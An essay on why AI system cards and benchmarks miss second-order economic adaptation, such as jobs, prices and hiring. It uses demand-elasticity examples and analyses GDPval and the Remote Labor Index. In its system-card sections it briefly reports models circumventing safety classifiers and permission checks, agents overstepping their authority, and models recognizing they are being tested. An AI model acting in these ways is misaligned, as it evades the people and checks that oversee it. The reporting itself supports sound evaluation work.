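# Why pre-deployment AI evaluations rarely track second-order economic adaptation

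## What second-order economic adaptation is

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before its release. Developers report the results in a system card, a document they publish alongside the model. Evaluators can test whether a model drafts a sound contract or refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not how many people will draft contracts for a living five years later, which depends on what firms, customers, schools and courts do once the model is on sale. A first-order effect is what a system does to the task or person it directly touches, such as saving an hour on a draft. Second-order adaptation consists of the changes in organization, prices, jobs, rules and behaviour that follow as people and institutions respond to the technology and to each other.

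Scientific research provides a current example. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined about 15 million anonymized interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. Those who reported a net time saving estimated it at just under seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of it on more research. The average excludes the other scientists, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so it overstates the gain for the whole group.

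Those hours are a first-order effect, but the same survey also found later effects. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and its staff think of twelve. The backlog grows by two a year. If AI doubles the ideas to twenty-four but the laboratory has the same benches, animals and technicians, it still tests ten and the backlog grows by fourteen. Discoveries increase only if the staff get better at choosing which ten to test.

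Checking AI outputs also takes up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time on verifying outputs and 46% spend more than a quarter. The work involved varies a great deal by field, since a mathematician reads a proof, while a biologist may have to run the experiment. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, from an interview with Codreanu, that about half of the respondents also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Nobody tests whether a model tends to make a chemist's research programme more cautious, and it is hard to see how anyone could before chemists had used it for a while.

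The survey is decent evidence that scientists perceive these shifts and weaker evidence that AI caused them. The recruiters used online panels, which may have brought in too many frequent AI users, and the answers are the scientists' own impressions. Codreanu also told Gamble that the study did not look at the quality of the waiting hypotheses, which affects what a backlog means for the pace of discovery. A backlog can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a laboratory losing a technician. Establishing how much of a change comes from AI is the problem of attribution, and it gets harder the further the change is from the person using the AI.

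Scientists tend to infer faster discovery directly from the hours saved. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier* that 98% of the academic scientists who answered their survey expect AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field, most often because research tasks will take less time. The paper's introduction cautions that faster work on some tasks may do little for overall scientific progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

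### From capability to economy

A model affects the economy in four stages: capability, adoption, reorganization within firms, and adjustment across markets and institutions. Capability is what the model can do when asked. Adoption is whether people use it, which depends on price, trust, habit, professional rules and who is liable for mistakes. For example, a model that drafts flawless contracts has no effect on an office if the office's insurer forbids using it.

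Reorganization starts when managers and workers rearrange tasks around the tool. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, list changes in daily workflows, job roles, and how teams coordinate and make decisions. They expect such changes to add up over longer periods to effects on productivity and profit. Whether those effects will be positive or negative is not obvious in advance. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a field study of generative AI at work in which the expected time savings turned into extra work. Employees handled several AI-assisted tasks at once, took on a wider range of duties, and found their days more intense and more fragmented. A manager who had seen only the model's test scores could reasonably have predicted that the tool would lighten their workload.

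In the last link, the responses of many firms combine to change the wider economy. Prices may fall, wages may rise or fall, universities may change what they teach, and courts and regulators may write new rules. Some of these are general-equilibrium effects, which appear only once prices, wages and quantities across many markets have adjusted to each other. Later links can also affect earlier ones. For example, a long queue of untested hypotheses makes laboratory capacity more valuable, which gives people a reason to build more of it or automate it, and that changes which tasks are worth giving a model.

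Pre-deployment evaluators observe the first link. They also observe the model's behaviour and safeguards, but these too are facts about the model. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) sort evaluation methods by the effects each can capture. They define a first-order effect as an immediate output of the system, a second-order effect as a longer-term impact that may follow from deployment, and a third-order effect as a broader change that may result from AI's role in society. Second-order adaptation, as defined above, includes both of the later kinds, since both come about through people's responses. On their scheme, benchmarking, which means running a model on a fixed set of tasks, captures only first-order effects, such as how often the answer is right and how long it takes. To study how productivity gains will transform different kinds of employment over time, they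 turn to program evaluation, the study of results in real settings. Exposure measures estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could perform or speed up, which expresses capability in terms of jobs without observing any of the later links.

Some evaluation methods include people, and Schwartz and colleagues say these can capture some second-order effects, such as whether a given group of users should expect productivity gains. A trial with real employees before release would tell evaluators more about adoption and about work inside one firm than any benchmark does, but it would still miss most of the last link, even with a larger sample. Suppose a city has twenty firms that draft contracts, and researchers give a new tool to one of them. That firm cuts its price, takes customers from the other nineteen and hires more staff, so the tool appears to create jobs. If all twenty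 firms had the tool, none could grow at its rivals' expense, and employment would depend on whether customers as a whole wanted more contracts.

Schwartz and Waters liken today's model tests to clinical trials and the missing study of everyday use to epidemiology. The comparison is good, but it slightly overstates what model tests can show. A blood-pressure pill does much the same for a patient whether or not the neighbours take it, whereas a drafting tool's effect on a law firm depends heavily on whether competing firms have one.

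### The same test score, two different outcomes

How many more contracts customers want at a lower price is a question about demand elasticity: the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose a tool halves the labour needed for each contract. Suppose also that labour is the only cost and that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, so the price halves too. Write *e* for the elasticity and let it be the same at every price. The number of contracts sold is then proportional to the price raised to the power −*e*, and halving the price multiplies it by 2^*e*. Each contract needs half the labour it did before. Total labour therefore changes by the factor

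0.5 × 2^*e* = 0.5^(1−*e*).

For a market that starts with 1,000 contracts at ten hours each, the formula gives these results:

| Demand elasticity | Contracts sold | Hours per contract | Total hours | Change in labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 5 | 7,070 | 29% fall |
| 1 | 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 5 | 14,140 | 41% rise |

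The model and its test score are the same in every row. A finding that the tool halves drafting time is equally consistent with a 29% fall in work and a 41% rise, because *e* is a property of the market, not the model. A large company that needs one lease for each of its buildings will not sign a second just because leases have become cheap, but small traders who now rely on verbal agreements might start to buy thousands of written contracts. Learning which kind of customer dominates requires studying customers.

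A more precise test doesn't help much either. If the evaluators find that the tool removes 55% of the labour, not 50%, the factor falls from 0.71 to 0.67 with an elasticity of 0.5, and rises from 1.41 to 1.49 with an elasticity of 1.5. The better measurement makes the loss slightly larger in the first case and the gain slightly larger in the second, but the evaluators still can't tell from it which case applies.

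The assumption about price matters just as much. If firms face little competition and keep the entire saving as profit, the price doesn't change, customers buy the same number of contracts, and labour halves whatever the elasticity. If firms pass on half of the saving, the price falls by a quarter. Labour then changes by the factor 0.5 × 0.75^(−*e*), which is about 0.77 for an elasticity of 1.5. That is a 23% fall, where the simple formula gave a 41% rise. With this smaller price cut, employment would hold steady at an elasticity of about 2.4. The price can also fall by only a quarter under full competition, if wages make up half of the cost of a contract and the rest goes on offices and insurance.

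Even this leaves out general-equilibrium effects. When a trade suddenly needs 41% more hours of drafting, its firms bid up the pay of people who can draft. Higher pay draws staff away from other employers and raises the price of contracts, which cancels part of the new demand. Over a longer period, the elasticity may also change as customers find new uses for cheap contracts.

Economists estimate elasticities from records of past prices and sales, and a careful economist could still estimate *e* for contracts this way before any model came out. But past prices have seldom halved, so the estimate has to extrapolate well beyond the data. Someone also has to collect the records, which a model developer's test suite does not contain.

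### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting to measure the market's elasticity runs into a problem that David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they cannot predict its effects well until it is widely used. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is entrenched, and change is "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming". This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is a standard reference in technology assessment, the systematic study of a technology's likely consequences to inform decision-makers.

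In the contract market, the developer can still change the tool's price, features and permitted users in the week before release, but does not know whether *e* is 0.5 or 1.5. Three years later, anyone with access to the trade's payrolls can make a reasonable estimate. By then the firms may have stopped taking on trainees, clients will have set their budgets by the new prices, and law schools may have dropped the drafting course. Most of these changes are outside the software, so although the developer can withdraw the model in an afternoon, that would not replace any trainees the firms did not hire during those three years.

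The dilemma is a matter of degree. People learn about a technology's effects gradually, and the technology becomes entrenched gradually, so there may be a period when people know enough to act and can still do so without too much difficulty. Whether a given technology has such a period, and how long it lasts, depends on whether anyone can foresee the adaptation, whether anyone can observe it as it happens, and whether anyone can act on what they learn. These three questions are easy to confuse.

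Some aspects of an adaptation are easier to predict than others. An economist who knew that laboratories were already short of bench space could have predicted a growing backlog of hypotheses without seeing an AI model. Predicting that two in five scientists would report such a backlog by September 2026 would have been much harder. A forecast may get the direction right but the size badly wrong, or get both right but miss the date by twenty years, and these errors have different consequences for someone planning a school or a pension scheme.

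Second-order adaptation is often hard to observe. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues point out that estimates of what companies gain from AI currently rest on surveys of executives, whose answers are more likely to reflect expectations and strategic signalling than actual changes. A developer can see from its own records that a law firm drafts more contracts with its model, but not that the firm has hired two fewer graduates. Someone who does count the graduates still has to work out whether AI caused the drop, since law firms also hire less in a recession.

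The people who understand a chain of effects may not have power over the step where action is needed. Google can survey scientists about their backlogs, but the capacity of most university laboratories depends on the budgets of funding agencies and universities. Some measures, however, need very little foresight. Unemployment insurance pays a drafter who was laid off because the elasticity turned out to be 0.5, and it also pays one who was laid off because the firm was badly run.

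## What the system cards of autumn 2026 measure and leave out

On 1 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organizations get direct access to Mythos, which refuses fewer requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is more than 200 pages long and divides its evaluations into seven areas. The page counts below come from its table of contents.

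| Area | Pages | What the evaluators want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | 31 | Could the model contribute to a catastrophe, through weapons, automated research or actions nobody authorized? |
| Cyber | 14 | How well does it exploit software flaws, and do the safeguards block misuse? |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | How does it answer harmful requests, users in distress and political questions? |
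| Agentic safety | 13 | Will it carry out malicious jobs, or obey instructions hidden in what it reads? |
| Alignment | 49 | Does it deceive, cheat or exceed its authority? |
| Model welfare | 27 | How does it describe its own circumstances, and what does it prefer? |
| Capabilities | 40 | How does it score on coding, science, office work and other tasks? |

No heading concerns labour markets, prices, or changes in firms and institutions. The only heading about workers refers to the crowd workers who help Anthropic improve and test its models.

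In most of these areas the evaluators run the model and record what it does. For example, they send it harmful and harmless requests and count the refusals, or plant hostile instructions in a web page and check whether the model follows them. For the alignment chapter they also monitored the model's use by Anthropic staff, and found it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model welfare chapter is also based on the model's behavior, in interviews and in its choices between tasks.

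When a test depends on how people react, evaluators often simulate the people. In one test the model ran an influence campaign, and a version without safeguards scored within the range of Anthropic's upper risk tier. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Results from a simulated economy would call for even more caution, because firms respond to each other as well as to the model.

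### Labour as a yardstick for danger

The card uses economic ideas mostly to measure danger. The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks. The higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concerns whether a model can replace a scarce specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five.

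The evaluators also had the model predict and design RNA sequences, a task that the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had already given to 57 people from the top of the American market for machine-learning biologists. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the best performers in that market. As with contracts, the effect on hiring would depend on how much more of the work employers want once it is cheap. Anthropic had no reason to study that effect, because it was testing whether the model brings weapons design closer.

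Another exercise is closer to a study of work. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Specialists still caught technical details that the model had missed.

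A sample of five teams is too small to show much about the value of expertise. Even if the same pattern held across ordinary laboratories, it would not show how specialists' pay will change, because every generalist team might now want an hour of a specialist's time to check its plan.

The closest thing to an economic section is a group of six benchmarks of professional tasks, about five pages in all. One of them, GDPval-AA, draws on work from 44 occupations. Another, Harvey AI's Legal Agent Benchmark, covers legal work like the contract example above. Each of its tasks reads like a partner's short request to an associate and comes with a folder of emails, templates and other files. Experts wrote the marking criteria, a median of 56 per task. Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria on average but met every criterion in only 19.1% of the 1,235 tasks.

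A law firm could draw opposite conclusions from those two figures. If a partner can spot the missing tenth in a few minutes, the tool saves most of an associate's day. If the partner has to reread every source document to find it, the tool may save little time and the firm still needs the associate. Someone would have to time lawyers at work to find out, and the result would apply only to their firm.

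AutomationBench, by the software company Zapier, places the model in a simulated company with 47 applications and layers of policy documents that the model must obey. A real company might rewrite those policies within months of acquiring such an agent. The benchmark keeps them fixed, which is reasonable for testing the agent but excludes any reorganization of the company.

### Adaptation inside the developer

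The card does report one case of second-order adaptation, at Anthropic itself. The company tries to measure how much its models speed up its research, because a dramatic acceleration would cross one of its risk thresholds.

The first-order effect and the later one differ greatly in size. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, than without AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold, yet the company estimated the effect on its overall progress at less than twofold. METR, a research organization that assessed Mythos 5.1 before release, suspects that the staff's estimates were too high. But both figures could be right. If AI makes two-thirds of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes one-sixth plus one-third of the old time, or half, so progress only doubles.

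Even here, it is hard to isolate AI's contribution. Anthropic believes its use of recent models has been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress, but it sees no clear sign of dramatic acceleration. If so, progress might have slowed without AI, and a steady rate would not show AI's large contribution. The company also warns that its indicators lag, so it would struggle to measure very recent acceleration.

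By November, when Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, an outside report from METR had put the acceleration of AI research inside the company at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) cites the report in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and disputes Anthropic's decision that the new model falls short of the threshold. Informed people still disagree about how much faster Anthropic works, even though it can consult its own code, logs, messages and staff. Anyone making a similar estimate for a few thousand law firms would lack comparable records.

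### OpenAI's cards in 2026 and 2023

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has different headings but covers mostly the same topics: harmful requests, resistance to attack, health advice, factual errors, alignment, and how easily people can monitor the model. OpenAI tracks three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Astra is its first model to reach the level OpenAI calls Critical in cybersecurity. The card has no section on work or the economy. Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's November card covers the safety topics in the same order as the September one, from the Responsible Scaling Policy to model welfare.

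The omission is most noticeable in an appendix that OpenAI added to the Astra card on 29 September about dots, which are agents that run continuously. Each dot has its own computer and browser, handles recurring work and follows up by email and Slack. OpenAI tested whether dots leak data, fall for hostile emails or exceed their instructions. In one test, a dot received a series of related tasks, and the limits of its authority often changed between tasks. Evaluators found moderate oversteps in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten.

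The number of tasks people give an agent in a row depends on how much they have come to trust it, so the rate of this failure in real offices will depend partly on how those offices adapt. Evaluators can measure the failure rate for any number of consecutive tasks, but they can't tell what number will become normal.

OpenAI once included a section on economic impacts in a system card, the one for GPT-4 in March 2023. The company warned that GPT-4 or later models might automate some jobs and displace workers, and it expected effects even on work that takes years of training, such as legal services. It noted that automation had historically increased inequality. It also promised to keep monitoring the economic effects through experiments on workers' performance and surveys of users and firms.

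In a separate section on acceleration, OpenAI said it was worried that releasing GPT-4 would set off a race between laboratories and lower safety standards. It recruited forecasters to predict how the timing and publicity of the release would change that risk, and they expected a longer delay and quieter publicity to reduce it. OpenAI also concluded that GPT-4's main international effect would probably be to raise demand for competing products in other countries. It called its methods experimental.

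The economic section contained no test or threshold, so it provided little evidence about jobs. The forecasting was more useful because it covered competitors' reactions, which are second-order adaptation, and OpenAI did it before release, asking about decisions it could still change. The Astra card's tests of AI self-improvement measure what the model can do, such as finding bugs in OpenAI's research experiments. The card has no comparable section on how rivals will respond.

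### Why the cards stop at the model

Evaluations may leave out economic adaptation partly because they serve a release decision, so evaluators look for results that could change it. Anthropic says that for models that do not push the frontier, it may leave out expensive studies because they are unlikely to alter the risk assessment. A finding that contracts will get cheaper would not stop a release. This can't be the whole reason, though, because the card also has 27 pages on model welfare and 40 on capabilities, and much of that has nothing to do with a release threshold. The forecasters in 2023 also used predictions of adaptation to advise on a release decision.

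Evaluators can fill nearly all the chapters by running one model. This method works for welfare interviews, coding scores and weapons tests, but not for labour markets. Of the possible explanations for why labour markets are left out, the documents support this one best. It also fits Anthropic's treatment of its own acceleration. The pace of research is a fact about the company, and Anthropic says it may publish such findings outside system cards because they are less tightly tied to individual releases.

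Evaluators also have little time. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. Evaluators can simulate the passage of time for a model, but not for a labour market. For dots, OpenAI gave Astra a clock, a way to wait, and deadlines of up to a simulated year. Developers can still add findings after the test period ends. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September to correct health scores, rewrite passages on alignment and add new products. It could also have added evidence about earlier models' effects on work.

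It is also very hard to separate the effect of one release from the effects of its rivals. Fable 5.1 and Astra came out two days apart. OpenAI added the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and the faster GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and dots a week later, and Fable 5.2 was out by 11 November. If law firms hired fewer graduates that autumn, no economist could say which of these releases was responsible. A card about one model can therefore reasonably leave such effects out, but they are still worth studying, because a government planning retraining seldom needs to know which model caused them.

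The lack of outcome data matters too, as the developers' choice of evidence shows. To estimate how Astra would behave as a coding agent, OpenAI reran more than 54,000 tasks from its own employees' work. Anthropic tests models on problems that its own engineers have solved, using old snapshots of its code, logs and messages. Each company studied itself, the one firm whose records it holds. OpenAI cautions that its results do not directly measure safety elsewhere, because outside use differs from internal use. Data on payrolls, prices and trainee numbers belong to the customers and, in some cases, to the customers' competitors, who may never have bought the model.

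It is harder to tell from documents whether the gap exists because nobody is responsible for the result. Under both cards, when a model crosses a risk threshold, or might, the developer has a duty to add classifiers, restrict access or tighten security. A forecast that graduate hiring will fall would trigger no such duty. The firms that stop hiring act lawfully and for their own reasons, and none of them is responsible for the total effect. One would expect the omission in that situation. One would also expect it if developers had never thought about the matter, but OpenAI clearly had by 2023.

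Developers may also have commercial reasons not to study second-order economic effects. A company that sells to employers gains little from reporting on the staff they lay off. But developers do not seem averse to publishing bad news in general. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent models, and OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Google and its partners reported growing backlogs in their survey of scientists, though not in a system card. Still, high scores on professional tasks help sales, and Anthropic withholds many of its indicators of acceleration because it considers them sensitive. Companies seldom write down their motives, so the commercial explanation is possible but unproven, and the cards would probably be almost as narrow even without such motives.

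### What the law requires

Anthropic has a compliance framework for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Neither requires a forecast of how a model will affect employment.

The European code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapters of Anthropic's card closely match this list, which may explain why the card includes a test of influence campaigns. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to economic security. A sudden, large loss of jobs could arguably count as one. But the developer is the first to judge whether it does, and the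 code gives far less guidance on such a loss than on the four named risks.

California's definition is narrower. The act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which means large-scale death or serious injury, or very great property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert help with weapons of mass destruction, an attack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The definition therefore excludes a gradual fall in junior hiring, which is not a single incident and leads to lost wages rather than property damage.

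The law helps explain why the cards cover some subjects, such as manipulation, but not why they omit others. The cards also include material that neither set of rules requires, such as 27 pages on model welfare, so the lack of a legal requirement doesn't explain an omission.

### Whether the narrow scope is right

The case for concentrating on catastrophic risks is strong. Nobody can undo an engineered pandemic, whereas a government can compensate and retrain a displaced drafter, though governments often do this badly. Tests for catastrophic risks can also give definite evidence of what a model can do. Working without human guidance, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, then adapted it to the official release in another 12.

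The developer can also act on the result by itself. It can train the model to refuse, block requests, vet users or hold the model back, but it doesn't control how many trainees a law firm hires. Evaluators have limited time, too, so a week spent on wage forecasts would leave less for other tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not complete its agentic tests of Astra's monitorability and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. And a weak economic chapter could do harm if readers mistook a benchmark score for an employment forecast.

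The argument from testability is weaker than it looks. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Because of this and the short test period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its biology tests because they may now be too easy for models, and Anthropic supplements its automated tests with the views of expert panels. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's marginal risk assessments "a function of vibes", although he thinks the resulting decisions are mostly good.

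If developers can use expert judgement to decide whether a model could replace a rare weapons specialist, they can also use it to make a rough statement about junior drafters, while acknowledging that the statement is uncertain and might be wrong. Difficulty of measurement can't justify leaving out one subject when developers accept that difficulty in another. Severity and control are better reasons for the narrow scope.

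Advocates of sociotechnical evaluation want evaluators to study a system together with the people and organizations that use it. Their complaint extends well beyond system cards. A systematic review of 84 papers on AI agents from 2023 to 2025 found technical metrics in 83% of them, safety measures in 53%, and human-centred and economic measures in 30% each. Only 15% combined technical and human-centred measures, so about half of the papers with human-centred measures left out technical ones. The reviewers also describe systems in healthcare, finance and retail that did well on technical metrics but failed in use because of human and contextual factors that nobody had measured.

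These counts show what researchers choose to measure, not what they ought to measure. An economic metric may be just the cost of running an agent, which is a first-order effect, so the share of papers that studied adaptation is probably well below 30%.

The reviewers' most persuasive point is that developers build towards whatever benchmarks reward. The Legal Agent Benchmark rewards drafts that meet its criteria. If it also scored how quickly a lawyer could find the remaining errors, developers would have a reason to make errors easy to find, which might matter more to a law firm than another two points of accuracy. Measuring this would require only some lawyers and a stopwatch, and it would bring evaluation closer to how offices use a model.

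It would still not measure prices, wages or hiring across a whole trade, and a system card may be the wrong place for those. Anthropic already publishes risk reports that cover all of its models, on a separate schedule from its releases. The August 2026 report covers the company's models and actions as of 15 July. A similar report on work and prices would not delay a release or have to separate one Claude model from the next, and a series of them could follow firms long enough to show how they respond. The report would still depend on records that customers and governments hold.

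## How GDPval and exposure scores measure paid work

Model testing comes closest to economics in two kinds of measurement, paid-work benchmarks and exposure scores. In the benchmarks, a model attempts tasks that an employer or client would pay for. Exposure scores are based on raters' judgement of an occupation's tasks.

### How GDPval works

OpenAI's *GDPval* supplies the tasks for GDPval-AA, one of the professional benchmarks in Anthropic's September card. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they picked about five occupations with the largest total pay, leaving out those whose work is mostly physical. They used GPT-4o to classify each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks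 were digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 selected occupations, which include accountants, lawyers, and audio and video technicians, earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote the tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually with files attached, and the expert's own finished work. In one, the sound technician of a touring band has to produce a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Other experts reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks an average of five times. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

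Another professional from the same occupation grades the work by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled submissions, which usually takes more than an hour. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats the human's, and the headline figure normally adds ties. The blinding is imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

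When GDPval launched in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons on a subset of 220 tasks, GPT-5 about 39% and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. That September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page listed several other benchmarks of professional work but no GDPval score.

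Most current comparisons use GDPval-AA, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs on the 220 public tasks. AI judges replace the human graders, and models compete with each other instead of a professional. The results are Elo ratings, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. GPT-5.2 led the first version with 1,428, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had changed its sampling and re-anchored the scale of version 2. By late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 2.1 with 1,866, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page. Models from Meta and Kimi were within ten points, well inside the margin of error.

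The ratings of 1,428 and 1,866 are on different scales, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. Version 2.1 fixes one DeepSeek model's rating at 1,600. Under the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5's work, rated 1,866, should beat that model's about 82% of the time, but the rating doesn't measure how often it would beat an accountant's.

### What a win is worth to an office

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save. In their simplest realistic case, a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

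*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *w* the win rate and *H* the time the professional needs alone. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the total comes to about 360 minutes. The professional works 1.12 times as fast as before. Without the reviewing and redoing, the figure would have been 90 times. For GPT-4o the same procedure was slower than working alone.

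In the formula, an office whose staff learned to review in half the time would gain as much as it would from a model with a win rate of 52%. The benchmark's review times come from graders who were seeing each task for the first time. An office that handles the same kind of document every week would presumably get quicker, but the benchmark doesn't measure by how much. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they judged about 3% of it catastrophic, for errors such as a wrong diagnosis.

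### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought finished projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and added some from elsewhere. The 240 projects include remodeling an engagement ring in 3D and animating an advertisement for a tree-care company. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

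The best agent at launch in October 2025 passed on 2.5% of projects. For Claude Fable 5, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a jump to 16.1% in July 2026, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%. Part of the rise may come from a better test set-up. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first round had one hour per project. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized its drafts until they were good enough or the money ran out. Because the 2025 scores come from the old set-up, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the model.

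| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Mostly work that freelancers had already done |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, graphic design |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Success means | A professional prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | A reasonable client would accept it as at least as good |
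| Best result at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best result in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Depending on which one of the February scores they saw, someone could have concluded that AI was about to take over office work or that it could do almost none of it. Brand and Burnham attributed the gap between the scores to longer projects and to models' weakness with images, sound and video. Project length now looks like the weaker explanation. GDPval win rates fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did about as well on long Remote Labor Index projects as on short ones. Models can do some work in minutes that takes a person hours, such as digital art, but they still can't transcribe music.

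When GPT-5's work lost on GDPval, the most common verdict was that it was acceptable but the human's was better. Some clients would have paid for that work, so GDPval isn't simply the more lenient test. The type of output probably explains most of the gap between the two tests. The tools explain some of it, since the software that agents had for 3D design and photo editing was often a poor substitute for what freelancers use.

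Automated grading makes absolute scores even harder to trust. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. GDPval-AA also relies on AI judges, so its rankings are more reliable than the size of the gaps between models.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out the parts of a job where people respond to each other. GDPval excludes tasks that involve communication with colleagues or a lot of tacit knowledge, and its requests contain all the context a worker needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, customer service, and work whose success takes months to judge, such as improving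 a website's search ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues calculate something close to a price effect, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which the total cost of the 240 projects falls if the buyer uses AI wherever AI succeeds and costs less. But the calculation assumes that the buyer orders the same 240 projects however cheap they become, so it does not account for demand elasticity.

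### Exposure scores

Raters can score hundreds of occupations for exposure because nobody has to perform the tasks. The standard example is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated the tasks in O*NET. A task has direct exposure if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. It has indirect exposure if the same saving would require software built on top of the model. Otherwise it has no exposure. The central measure counts direct exposure in full and indirect exposure at half weight. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, three directly exposed and four indirectly exposed, its score is (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10, or 50%.

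People who had already worked for OpenAI assessing its models' output applied the rubric, and so did GPT-4. The human raters knew language models well but had not worked in most of the occupations they rated. The main estimates from these ratings are that about 80% of US workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected. Researchers still quote these figures, for example in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*

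The time savings behind those shares can be small. If AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up a tenth of someone's work, it saves 5% of their working time, or two hours in a forty-hour week. The rubric also doesn't distinguish tools that help workers from tools that replace them, because both halve the time.

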